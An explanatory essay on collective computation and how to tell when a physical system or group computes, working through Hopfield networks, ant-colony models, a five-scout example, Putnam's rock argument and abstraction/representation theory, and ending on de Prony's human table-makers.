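# Collective computation and how to tell when a group computes

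## What collective computation means and where the idea comes from

Collective computation is computation that a group performs through its members' interactions. Researchers have used the idea to study networks of neurons, ant colonies, monkey troops and human markets. It draws on theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can do and what resources they need, and on physics, where researchers have long studied systems with very many interacting parts.

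When an ant colony loses its nest, scouts go out, inspect cavities, and return to recruit nestmates. In time the whole colony moves into one cavity, often a good one. The move is orderly, but so is the growth of a crystal, and few people would say that a crystal computes its shape. Besides behaving in an orderly way, what would the ants have to do for it to be true that the colony computed which nest was better?

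Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, report that scientists have no consensus on how to say which computation an arbitrary physical system performs. They find universal agreement only that the digital machines of computer science count as computing, and an ant colony is very different from those machines.

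### Patterns, good answers and computations

In March 2021 the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico, held a workshop on the foundations of intelligence. Jessica Flack, an evolutionary biologist who directs the institute's Collective Computation Group, used her talk to distinguish three literatures that are often confused. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the talk. Research on pattern formation seeks to explain complex patterns, such as synchronised movement, that arise from parts following simple rules. Research on collective intelligence is mainly about whether the outcome of a group's behaviour solves a problem or improves fitness. Research on collective computation "blends elements of theoretical computer science and mechanics" to describe how groups compute.

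This distinction gives three different ways to study the homeless colony. Someone studying pattern formation would explain why the ants end up in one column instead of several. Someone studying collective intelligence would compare the nest they chose with the ones they passed over. Someone studying collective computation would explain what information the ants took in, what they shared with one another, and how that determined their choice.

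The three can occur separately. Starlings may wheel together whether or not it benefits them. If an outsider averages a hundred people's guesses, the average may be excellent even though the guessers never interacted. And a group could presumably compute a wrong answer, as a calculator does when somebody mistypes a number. Flack works where computation and intelligence overlap, on the mechanisms by which groups reach outcomes that help them. Most of the interesting animal examples fall in this overlap. It is also easiest there to assume that a colony computed because it chose well, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

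### What mechanics adds

Mechanics here means mostly statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the large-scale behaviour of a collection from the interactions of its parts, such as the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. It also covers the physical limits on handling energy and information. Millhouse and colleagues report that Flack includes mechanics because living things work under these limits, so anyone judging how a group solves a problem has to take them into account.

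The best-known limit is Landauer's bound. Erasing a bit means forcing a two-state device into one particular state, whichever state it was in before. If both starting states were equally likely, erasure releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Wolpert and colleagues consider the bound almost useless for analysing real computers, because a process can reach it only if it is free of other constraints. Real computers have to finish in a finite time, and most digital ones run on a clock. Both constraints increase the heat released. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, come within a factor of ten or so of the bound, while typical artificial computers exceed it by several orders of magnitude.

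One of their examples applies directly to groups. Suppose two bits depend on each other, in the extreme case always agreeing, and a separate device erases each one at Landauer's bound. Together the devices release 2*kT* ln 2 of heat. Bits that always agree contain only one bit of uncertainty between them, so a process that acted on the pair could in principle release half as much. The overall erasure is therefore inefficient even though each device is as efficient as physics allows for a single bit.

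Theoretical computer science measures the communication that networks of interacting computers need by counting the messages they send and the rounds of communication they use. Like thermodynamic requirements, these communication requirements limit what a group could compute. They do not by themselves show that it computes anything, since things that do not compute, such as a cooling stone, also obey the laws of thermodynamics.

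### From neurons to monkeys

The idea of collective computation is older than the term. John von Neumann asked in the mid-twentieth century how computers and brains are alike, and Norbert Wiener looked for links between computers, nervous systems and societies. The wording goes back to *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), a paper on memory by the physicist John Hopfield. Large numbers of atoms produce stable magnetic domains, and fluids produce vortices, through interaction alone. Hopfield asked whether large numbers of simple neurons might produce something useful in the same way.

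The *state* of a system is its complete condition at one moment. In Hopfield's model, each of *N* neurons either fires (1) or stays silent (0), so the state is a string of *N* ones and zeros. The *dynamics* is the rule by which the state changes. In this model, each neuron at random moments adds up the strengths of its connections from the neurons that are firing, then fires if the sum is above a threshold and goes silent if it is below. Storing a pattern means raising the connection strength between neurons that have the same value in the pattern and lowering it between neurons that differ.

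Why would such a network remember anything? Hopfield defined a quantity he treated as an energy,

*E* = −½ Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ (summed over all *i* ≠ *j*),

where *V*ᵢ is the value of neuron *i* and *T*ᵢⱼ the strength of the connection from *j* to *i*. Suppose that connections are equally strong in both directions and thresholds are zero. Then a neuron switches on only when its weighted sum is positive and off only when the sum is negative, and either change lowers *E*. The network has finitely many states, so it cannot go downhill forever and must come to rest. If it has not stored too many patterns, the patterns are among the resting places, and a network that starts near one will usually roll into it. Hopfield's illustration was a full reference to a 1941 physics paper, recovered from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". The mathematics is that of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism.

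In Hopfield's simulations with 30 neurons and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting states ended in an assigned memory. When the starting state differed from a memory in no more than five places, the network found the nearest memory over 90% of the time. About 10% of the random runs ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Those runs followed the same rule, and their final states were just as stable. A run counted as recall, rather than mere settling, only because Hopfield had stored its final state as a memory. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* describes how biophysicists have since applied the model well beyond memory, for instance to how cells acquire their type and how mixed structures assemble themselves. So we cannot tell from the equations alone which systems compute.

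The phrase "collective computation" was in a title by 1987, when Hopfield and David Tank published *Collective Computation in Neuronlike Circuits* in Scientific American. In *Neurons, Dynamics and Computation* (1994), Hopfield used "computing" in a "very fuzzy sense" to mean doing a useful task of a kind that a digital computer can also do. He viewed a computer as a device that turns inputs into outputs. An *input* is what the system receives or starts from, such as a fragment of a reference, and an *output* is the result we read off, such as the whole reference. Digital computers can model most physical systems, so Hopfield also warned that being able to model a brain on one does not make the brain a computer, and his warning applies to ants too.

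In the 1990s the phrase "collective computation" spread to cellular automata, which are rows or grids of identical simple machines that respond only to their neighbours. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das studied them in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, hoping to learn how collective computation evolves in nature. Each cell is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and its input. A turnstile is one of the simplest examples, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

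At about the same time, Solé and Delgado (1996) applied the idea to ant colonies in *Universal Computation in Fluid Neural Networks*. They pointed out that a colony resembles a neural network whose connections keep changing as the ants move. They simulated ants on a grid, each in one of two states, with a chemical signal either present or absent at each of two opposite corners. An ant that meets enough of the chemical releases more of it, and the chemical makes ants more likely to switch state, so a signal from either corner can spread until most of the colony has switched. If a colony with most ants in the normal state represents 1 and a colony with most ants switched represents 0, the result is 1 only when both signals are absent. The colony therefore acts as a NOR gate, and suitably connected NOR gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

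This was part of an argument that colonies could in principle compute anything computable. The standard for that is the *Turing machine*, an imaginary computer from the 1930s that follows a fixed table of instructions and reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. For example, one such machine adds 1 to a binary number by moving left from the last digit, changing each 1 to 0 until it meets a 0 or a blank, and writing a 1 there. By the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any *algorithm*, which is a finite list of definite steps for getting from an input to an output, such as long division. Michael Lachmann and Guy Sella had already argued that ant colonies could reach this standard, but Solé and Delgado found some of their assumptions ad hoc because each component of the model had its own set of equations. Solé and Delgado's gate is more natural,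 but it still shows what a simulated colony can do, and only observation could show that living ants do it.

Flack and Krakauer (2011) applied the phrase to social life in *Challenges for complexity measures*, where they wrote of "collective social computation". Flack described the idea to a general audience in Quanta Magazine's *How Nature Solves Problems Through Computation* (2017), with macaques as an example. The macaques learn more or less separately who can win fights. They then exchange special signals, and the network of signals reflects how far the group agrees about each animal's ability to use force. Evolution and learning, rather than a programmer, refine this process, and the result may or may not suit the environment.

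The Collective Computation Group, which Flack runs with David Krakauer, distinguishes physics from biology by saying that physical systems produce order by minimising energy, while living systems also process information. Hopfield's network makes this distinction harder to maintain because it recalls a memory by decreasing *E*, although *E* is a mathematical quantity and need not be physical energy.

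Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, treat a flock of pigeons as a pool of computational resources that includes each bird's senses and memory and the information that passes between birds. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, extend the approach to whole societies and distinguish where information is held from where the computing happens. In an election, the voters' preferences are spread across the country, but one commission counts the votes. In an idealised free market, the information is just as spread out, but prices come from trading among the members rather than from a central body, which makes the market the better candidate for collective computation.

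### Five scouts

Suppose five ant scouts have to choose between two nest sites, north and south, one of which is better. Each scout inspects the sites and forms an opinion, which is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The scouts then signal to one another, and may change their opinions, until all five favour the same site. All five agree before signalling only about 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.088), so they usually need to signal to reach agreement.

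The group's state is a list of five opinions, and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists. Its dynamics are the rule that determines which scout changes its opinion and when. The output is the site they agree on. The input could be either the five first opinions or the actual quality of the sites, and the choice matters. If three scouts are mistaken and the group goes with the majority, it has computed the majority opinion correctly but chosen the worse site.

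*Coarse-graining* simplifies a description by treating many detailed states as one. Counting how many scouts favour north, without noting which ones, reduces 32 states to 6. If all scouts follow the same rule and each is equally likely to signal to any other, the current count is enough to predict how the count will change. If one scout has more influence than the rest, the prediction also depends on whether that scout favours north.

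*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If the two sites are equally likely to be the better one, a single scout's opinion provides about 0.03 bits of information about which is better, while an infallible scout's would provide 1 bit.

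### Five accounts and a sceptical view

Whether the five scouts compute depends on what computing requires. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) argue in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that a group computes when its changes of state match the steps of an abstract machine, given a rule for reading the group's states as the machine's. On a second account, the scouts compute only if their states stand for an answer to someone or something that reads them. Flack ties computation to adaptive problem solving, which she breaks down into seven elements, from the environment to the criteria for stopping. In the study of distributed algorithms, the scouts compute if they follow a definite procedure whose result can be proved. Information theorists look for members that store, pass on and combine information, and they try to measure each of these from records of behaviour. Sceptics hold that the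 ants' rules of interaction already explain what the colony does, and that the word "computation" adds only a metaphor.

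## Computing as matching an abstract machine

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel call a pocket calculator a *constructed computer* because people built it with a decoding in mind. Its designers settled in advance which voltages count as which digits, so anyone with the manual can check whether it adds correctly. An ant colony, a brain or a cell is a *non-constructed computer* because it has no manual, and whoever studies it has to work out a decoding afterwards. Wolpert and Korbel concede that this distinction depends on the observer. An alien who came across a laptop and a brain might call both constructed, one by people and the other by evolution, or might call neither constructed because it had no manual for either. Their test for computing is the same for constructed and non-constructed computers.

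### The emulation condition

A *dynamic system* is a triple (*X*, *T*, *f*), where *X* is the set of states the system can be in, *T* is a set of times, and *f* is the rule of change. If the system is in state *x* at time *t*, its state at time *t*′ is *f*(*t*, *t*′, *x*). If no time passes, the state doesn't change, so *f*(*t*, *t*, *x*) = *x*. Running the system from *t* to *t*″ must give the same result as running it from *t* to *t*′ and then from *t*′ to *t*″.

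The abstract machine is a dynamic system too, (*Y*, *T*, *g*). Its states *y* are values of computational variables, such as the symbols on a tape, and *g* is the rule by which they change. What connects the two systems is the *encoding* φ, which assigns to each machine state *y* a set φ(*y*) of physical states that count as *y*. These sets never overlap, so φ also works backwards, as a *decoding* φ⁻¹ that takes any physical state to its machine state. The physical system *emulates* the machine if, for every *y* and every pair of times with *t*′ later than *t*,

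*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*)).

The left side is the set of physical states the system can be in at *t*′ if it starts at *t* in a state that counts as *y*. The right side is the set of physical states that count as the machine's result when it runs from *y* over the same period. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", so every state on the left has to be among those on the right. So encoding *y*, letting the system run and decoding the outcome has to give the same answer as running the machine.

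The definition is broad. The machine can be as simple as a turnstile, and it doesn't have to halt, so the definition suits brains and colonies, which keep making decisions. In one of Wolpert and Korbel's examples, a network of chemical reactions has starting concentrations as its input and final concentrations as its output. If molecules of A and B combine one to one into C until either runs out, the final amount of C is the smaller of the two starting amounts, so the reaction computes a minimum.

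Some systems that mathematicians describe as computers do not meet this definition. In some idealised fluid flows, the path from a given point enters a certain region if and only if a given Turing machine halts. Wolpert and Korbel do not count these flows as emulating the machine, because the path shows only whether the machine halts, not what it writes or the steps it goes through.

### Majority rule and random copying

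For the five scouts, *X* contains the 32 possible lists of opinions. Let the machine have two states, north and south, where *y* is the site that most scouts favour. Then φ(north) contains the 16 lists in which at least three scouts favour north, and φ(south) contains the other 16. Let *g* leave *y* unchanged, so the site with the early majority is also the final choice.

If every scout adopts the majority opinion, the condition holds. The scouts can start from any of the 16 north lists and will finish with five votes for north, a list that belongs to φ(north). The same goes for south. The example also shows why the condition uses ⊆ instead of an equals sign, since all 16 starting lists lead to the same final list.

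Now suppose that at each signal one scout, picked at random, copies the opinion of a random partner. With three scouts for north and two for south, a north scout copies a south scout with probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10, and north then loses its majority. A south scout copies a north scout with probability 2/5 × 3/4, which is also 3/10. The two probabilities are equal at every other split as well, so the average number of scouts for north stays at three. The number must end at five or zero, so it must end at five with probability 3/5 to keep that average. In the other 2/5 of runs, all five scouts settle on south, even though most of them initially favored north. Those runs start in φ(north) and finish in φ(south), so the condition fails.

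The copying scouts may still compute something else. Wolpert and Korbel note that the definition extends easily to machines whose rule *g* involves chance. One such machine keeps the number *k* of scouts who favor north. At each signal, *k* rises by one with probability *k*(5 − *k*)/20 and falls by one with the same probability. This machine matches the copying scouts exactly, and it computes a lottery in which each scout's first opinion is one ticket. A chance machine with only the states north and south would not match them, because north's risk of losing its majority at the next signal is 3/10 after a 3–2 split and zero after a 4–1 split.

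If each scout is right 60% of the time, majority rule takes the group to the better site about 68% of the time, while random copying does so 60% of the time, the same as a single scout. Whether a group meets the condition does not depend on this difference. The condition identifies which machine a group matches, so a group that reliably matched a machine for picking the worse site would also meet it.

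### Rocks, walls and universal machines

Korbel says in *What does it mean to compute?* (2026), a Santa Fe Institute news article on the framework, that researchers can now state what a given system computes because the mapping between system and machine is explicit. This is true once someone has chosen a mapping, but an older argument in philosophy suggests that such mappings are far too easy to find.

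The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping pairs its states with the computation's states so that the transitions match. In 1988 he turned against the idea that minds are computations of this sort. Shagrir (2012) recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that Putnam proved that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) realises every finite automaton.

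Putnam's method starts with a run of an automaton, say A, B, C, B, and a rock observed for four minutes. Heat, light and vibration keep disturbing the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same state, and the four minutes supply four different states. If we label the first state A, the second and fourth B, and the third C, the rock has gone through the automaton's run. The method works for any rock and any automaton without inputs and outputs. Putnam's result is weaker for automata that have them, because the labels must respect what goes in and what comes out, but infinitely many automata still lead from any given input to any given output. John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, the gravel under the colony computes which nest is better just as truly as the colony does.

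Wolpert and Korbel also sketch a proof of a milder result, that a single physical system with fixed dynamics can support infinitely many computations. A *universal* Turing machine takes as input a description *p* of any other Turing machine and an input *x* for that machine, and outputs what that machine would output. Some physical systems can act as universal machines. If *p* describes a machine that adds, and we consider only the starting states that encode this *p* with some *x*, then the system adds under that encoding. It multiplies if *p* instead describes a machine that multiplies, and the same holds for each of the infinitely many other Turing machines. The sketch covers only starting states and results, but Wolpert and Korbel write that with more work it extends to the steps in between.

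The two results would be very different in force whether or not laptops were familiar. A laptop runs many programs in just the way the sketch describes, and for each program it gives the right output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. The rock's labels, by contrast, come from a run that somebody had already worked out.

### What would have happened otherwise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a simpler example, in which a rock warms in the morning sun one degree at a time, say from 10 degrees to 13. If even temperatures count as 0 and odd ones as 1, the rock produces 0101, as does a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. But whether a rock at 10 degrees goes on to 11 depends on the sun. Under a cloud it might stay at 10, and 0 would follow 0, which never happens in that NOT gate. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement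 Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Putnam's argument on such grounds. An implementation has to match the abstract machine in the transitions that would have happened from other states and under other conditions, as well as in those that did happen.

The emulation condition already includes much of this demand. It applies to every physical state in φ(*y*), whether or not the system ever visits it, and in the version published in 2026 the sets φ(*y*) must together cover all of *X*. So one morning's readings are not enough. But the analyst chooses *X* and *T*, and can avoid the demand by choosing them so narrowly that they leave out the cloud.

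Chalmers also saw that counterfactuals alone would not rule out the rock. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which ticks through distinct states regardless of outside conditions, and a dial with one setting for each state the automaton could start in. Every combination of dial setting and clock reading then leads reliably to the next, so labels of Putnam's kind match the automaton's transitions for every setting. Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several components and required a separate physical part for each component. Groups fit this requirement unusually well. For example, each of the five entries in the scouts' list is the opinion of a different ant.

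Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the particular series of states it passed through. A film of a single emigration records only a trace. Majority rule, random copying and a rule of following the oldest scout could all fit the film, so an experimenter would have to start colonies from different splits of opinion to tell them apart. Jack Copeland's objection to Putnam, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, suggests a further precaution. Putnam picks the computation first and invents labels to fit it, whereas a genuine user fixes the labels and then lets the system produce answers. A biologist can likewise choose a decoding using one set of emigrations and test it on another.

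### How much work the decoding does

Someone had to work out the automaton's run before labelling the rock, so the labels contain the entire computation and the rock contributes nothing. Wolpert and Korbel want to exclude encodings and decodings that hide a computation like this. In the extreme case, the starting state is already the answer, and the system only has to preserve it.

They suggest limiting the time or memory a Turing machine would need for the encoding and decoding. A common limit is *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a system solved a problem that can't be solved in polynomial time, an observer would know that the encoding and decoding alone had not solved it.

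Most of what an animal group might compute is much easier than that. Counting votes falls well within polynomial time, so the limit permits a decoding that does the counting itself. The two-state machine for the scouts has this fault. Decoding a list as "north" requires finding its majority, so the decoding has computed the answer before any scout signals, and *g* then leaves that answer unchanged.

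A machine with more states removes the fault. Let *Y* contain all 32 lists, and let *g* replace each list with the unanimous list that follows its majority. The condition still holds under majority rule and still fails under random copying, but the decoding now only records each scout's opinion, and the scouts find the majority themselves. Afterwards an observer can learn the majority's choice by looking at any one scout. So for easy computations, a useful limit on the decoding would have to be far tighter than polynomial time, perhaps allowing it to look at only one member at a time.

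### Robust mapping

In *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini summarise the account they developed in their 2024 book. Its central requirement is *physical-computational equivalence*, which means that each physical state must carry exactly the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto. The warming rock fails because you can tell from a temperature of 12 degrees that this is the second 0 of the run, but you can't tell that from the symbol 0 alone.

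Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains how the book deals with a construction like Chalmers's. The states map and the transitions are lawful, so the description is "weak" in Anderson and Piccinini's terms. Without the equivalence it is not "robust", and only robust descriptions pick out systems that compute. A "strong" description also requires that an agent can use the system for a computational purpose.

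For the random copiers, the two-state machine fails the requirement because "north" covers both a 5–0 lead, which is safe, and a 3–2 lead, which is not. A machine that tracks the number of scouts for north does better, provided that all the scouts behave alike. Under majority rule, "north" predicts the future perfectly, but an observer can still tell from a 3–2 split that the scouts have not finished signalling, just as the temperature shows where the rock is in its run. The machine with 32 states avoids this problem because each state corresponds to a single list, and it also leaves the counting to the scouts.

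Living ants are a harder case. An ant that favours north may be fresh or tired, close to the nest or far away. If such details affect how soon it changes its opinion, "favours north" leaves out relevant information about the ant's physical condition. Engineers avoid the equivalent problem by designing circuits in which every voltage within a band has the same effect. Biologists would have to measure whether evolution has done something similar for ants. An exact match seems unlikely, so they would also have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept. Anderson and Piccinini see the strictness as a strength because, they argue, their account excludes the claim that every physical system computes something and the stronger claim that each one performs a great many computations.

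### Preserving composition

In *Physical Computing*, Dehghani and Caterina (2022) define physical computation using category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into a composite arrow from A to C. Their physical category has physical systems as objects and processes as arrows, while their abstract category has data types as objects and programs as arrows. A *functor* *R* maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of the other so that *R*(*q* ∘ *p*) = *R*(*q*) ∘ *R*(*p*), where *q* ∘ *p* means "*p*, then *q*". A physical computation is a pair of functors between these categories, one in each direction.

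In the strict version, mapping from the physical category to the abstract one and back returns exactly the starting point. This condition would be hard for ordinary computers to meet, since many voltages count as the same 1 and the original voltage can't be recovered from it. Dehghani and Caterina also allow a looser pairing, called an *adjunction*, so that different devices can realise the same computation.

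Composition matters for groups that decide in stages. Suppose nine scouts form three parties of three, each party chooses north or south by majority, and the parties then vote. If two parties favour north by 2–1 and the third favours south by 3–0, north wins although five of the nine scouts favour south. A functor has to take the whole process to the composite of its stages. If it takes each stage to a majority, it must therefore take the whole process to a majority of majorities, not to the majority of all nine scouts.

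Dehghani (2024), in *When Does a Physical System Compute?*, writes that the framework also rules out arbitrary labels like those on Putnam's rock. Composition alone does not rule them out. Two steps of warming take the rock from 10 degrees to 12, the labels assign 0 to both temperatures, and two NOTs in a row also return 0 to 0. The labels fail only in the case of the cloud, so the framework excludes them only if the physical category includes what happens under clouds. Dehghani and Caterina include a condition about what the system would have done in other circumstances, so their reply to Putnam depends on the same requirement as Chalmers's. Wolpert and Korbel's dynamic systems already obey a law of composition.

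### Which computation is the colony's?

A colony could pass all these tests for more than one machine. Solé and Delgado's simulated colony acted as a NOR gate under their choice of labels. If every label is swapped, the absence of a signal counts as 1, and so does a colony with most ants switched. The output is then 0 only when both inputs are 1, so the same colony is a NAND gate. The swap doesn't change the ants, their responses to other signals or the difficulty of decoding. Shagrir argues that theories of implementation designed to rebut Putnam's argument still allow one system to implement several automata at once.

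Wolpert and Korbel acknowledge that it may be ill-posed to ask for "the" computation a system performs, and they formalise the question of identifying all the machines it emulates. One way to shorten the list of candidate machines is to assume the system has a particular goal. Some neuroscientists give an animal a task, assume its brain is close to optimal at it, and infer the algorithm from the brain's response. But nobody knows the goal of most natural systems. Ants choosing a nest might be seeking the best site or trying to minimise their time in the open, and the two goals suggest different computations.

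Wolpert and Korbel also consider measuring how much a system computes without identifying what it computes. One candidate measure is how fast the shortest description of a system's record grows as the record gets longer. This growth is fastest for random records, such as those of coin tosses, so the method depends on separating computation from noise. They also propose cutting communication within a group and seeing how much its behaviour changes, which would not identify what the group was computing.

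Anderson and Piccinini maintain that the computation a system performs is an objective and determinate fact. Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, doubts that we need a single criterion to separate legitimate descriptions from illegitimate ones. He compares this to counting, where the number of things depends on what we count as a thing. On this view, biologists should ask which computational descriptions of a colony serve their purposes. That seems reasonable for choosing between NOR and NAND, where the choice matters little. It seems less reasonable for choosing between majority rule and a lottery, because they predict different behaviour and an experiment can decide between them.

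Mistakes are also a problem. Suppose the scouts nearly always follow the majority, but one day a scout misreads a signal and the group goes the other way. Strictly, the group no longer emulates the majority machine. We can add chance to *g*, but then the mistake becomes part of what the machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for accounts based on causes, under which a faulty calculator computes a different function. To call the scouts' choice a mistake, we need to know what they were supposed to compute. That has to come from something besides the match, such as a purpose the choice serves or somebody who relies on the answer.

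## Computing as use by someone who reads the answer

A calculator that shows 11 for 2 + 3 has made a mistake because somebody wanted the sum. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) includes such a user in its definition, under which computing means using a physical system to predict how an abstract evolution will turn out. An abstract evolution is a series of steps in mathematics or logic, such as an addition. Under this framework, called *abstraction/representation theory*, a system does not compute merely because its changes match the steps of an abstract machine. Something must also put a question into the system and take an answer out.

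### The compute cycle

Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, imagine a person who has two apples in one hand and three in the other and wants to know how many there are. If the person uses a calculator, the *compute cycle* has five steps:

1. Encode: the person turns the question about apples into the abstract sum 2 + 3.
2. Instantiate: the person presses keys, which puts the calculator into a physical state that stands for the sum.
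3. Run: the circuits change state according to the laws of physics.
4. Represent: the person takes the lit segments on the display as the number 5.
5. Decode: the person turns the number 5 into "five apples".

Wolpert and Korbel's encoding φ combines the first two steps. Abstraction/representation theory separates them because only the second goes from the abstract to the physical, which is hard. Some things that can be described, such as a unicorn, can't be built.

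As in Wolpert and Korbel's condition, using the device must give the same answer as doing the arithmetic. Horsman and colleagues draw the two routes as a square, with the arithmetic along the top and the calculator's changes of state along the bottom, and say that the diagram *commutes* when the answers agree. Real devices are imperfect, so the theory allows a tolerance, ε, which is the largest permitted distance between the arithmetic answer, *a*, and the device's answer, *b*.

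People test a calculator by following both routes and comparing the results. Someone using it follows only the lower route, since they would not need the calculator if they already knew the answer. They rely on a well-tested theory of how the device works, which Horsman and colleagues make one of the conditions for computing.

How large ε may be depends on what the answer is for. *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation* (Horsman, Kendon and Stepney, 2018) discusses an experiment in which a slime mould grew through a maze with food at both ends, then shrank back towards a short path between them. In two of 19 runs no path formed, and in three the mould kept occupying every branch. When one route was 20% shorter than the other, the mould took the shorter one every time it settled on a single route. When the difference was only 2%, it took the shorter route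 five times and the longer one six times. Someone could compute with this mould if they can repeat the run and accept a slightly long path, but not if they need the very shortest one.

The theory also explains what makes an answer a mistake, which merely matching a system to an abstract machine does not. Scientists judge a model against the physical system, so a biologist whose model of slime mould makes a wrong prediction changes the model. In computing, the abstract sum is the standard, so when a calculator shows 11 for 2 + 3, the owner repairs the calculator.

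### Who can be the user?

Something physical has to do the encoding and decoding. Horsman and colleagues first called it the computational entity and later the *representational entity*. It is usually a person, but it need not be human or conscious. Communication engineers routinely treat a circuit or a photodetector as the sender or receiver of a message. An AI program that entered sums into a calculator and used the results would also be a user. A cat that typed a program for solving a differential equation by walking across a keyboard would not be a user, because it cannot encode or decode such equations.

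A living thing might also contain its own user. In the theory's terms, a laptop is *open* because its user is outside it, while the laptop and its owner together form a *closed* system. An organism that is closed by itself computes intrinsically. This is hard to establish, because we can't ask a bacterium what it is representing. An observer may also become the user without noticing, by treating something as an answer when the organism doesn't use it as one.

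Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, therefore look for signals whose physical form is arbitrary. A word can have the same meaning whether someone speaks, writes or signs it. Likewise, a different molecule could in principle replace one that matters to a cell for what it stands for, but not one the cell needs for its physical or chemical properties.

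Horsman and colleagues apply this test to *chemotaxis*, the way bacteria steer towards food. When receptors on the surface of *Escherichia coli* detect a fall in nutrients, a protein inside the cell attaches a phosphate group to another protein, CheY, which moves to the motor that drives the cell. Once enough CheY has bound there, the motor reverses, and the cell tumbles and sets off in a new direction. A slower reaction adjusts the receptors, which gives the cell a memory of recent conditions. In a related system in *Bacillus subtilis*, CheY with phosphate has the opposite meaning and promotes smooth swimming. Other species connect similar proteins to receptors for different foods. Horsman and colleagues conclude that CheY carries a signal and that the bacterium is its own representational entity.

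The genetic code also passes this test. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter words, and small molecules called transfer RNAs match each word to an amino acid. Several words can mean the same amino acid, and a word's meaning can vary. TGA usually means "stop", but in vertebrate mitochondria it means tryptophan. In principle, someone could replace all the transfer RNAs, rewrite the DNA to suit them, and still get the original proteins.

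Photosynthesis does not count as computation under this definition. When light strikes a leaf, its energy travels through a group of molecules to a reaction centre. Physicists can model the energy's movement as a quantum walk, a process that quantum computers can use to find short paths, and some concluded that the leaf was computing the shortest route. Horsman and colleagues reply that the leaf needs the energy itself, which other carriers could transport but a message could not replace.

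Wood and coal can substitute for each other in a stove, but neither is a signal, so the existence of a substitute is not enough to show representation. Horsman and colleagues accept that alternative carriers are only a strong sign of representation, which a detailed study of the biology has to confirm. Their test is also more direct evidence of signalling than of computing. In their theory, sending a message is the simplest computation, one whose output equals its input, and they leave open how much a cell must do to a signal before it counts as computing in a fuller sense.

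### Bacteria, heaters and steam engines

Stepney and Kendon are less hesitant about bacteria. They add the user to the diagram, which turns the square into a cube, with the user's states on the back face and the computer's on the front. In their simplified example, the bacterium's problem is to move if there is food. Food at the front of the cell produces one chemical, and a chain of reactions leads to a second chemical at the rear, which switches on the motor. The bacterium is the user, and the chain of reactions is its computer. If the second chemical failed to bind to the motor, the bacteria would need to evolve a different chemical, just as a faulty calculator would need repair.

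A bacterium can also compute for someone else. Biologists have proposed altering bacterial genes so that the bacteria turn chosen inputs into useful outputs. The user is then the person who reads the output. That person can explain what the inputs mean, so nobody needs the arbitrariness test to show that there is representation.

In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to devices such as thermostats. Engineers call the thing being controlled, such as a heater, the *plant*. The controller compares the plant's output with a set value and sends back a correction. Horsman and colleagues identify the plant as the user, standing in for the engineer who designed it, and conclude that every controller computes.

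The most disputed case that Horsman and colleagues discuss is the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and lift a collar, which closes the steam valve a little. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representing anything, and that minds might work that way too. Horsman and colleagues answer that the height of the collar represents the engine's speed, and that this explains why engineers shaped the linkages as they did. They still deny that the governed engine as a whole is a computer, because its owner wants steady motion from it rather than an abstract answer.

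If a heater can be a user, the requirement may not exclude anything. A lake whose outflow increases as the water rises also returns to a steady level, and it has no engineer. If the lake doesn't compute, then counting the heater as a user must depend largely on the plant having an engineer. Ant colonies have no engineer either, so this extension may not cover them.

### People who made tables

Whether a group computes is easier to judge when it is clear who uses the answer. Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who calculated. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised three groups to produce large tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. A few mathematicians chose the formulas. A second group used them to work out starting values and prepare worksheets. The third group, several dozen people, filled in the sheets using only addition and subtraction.

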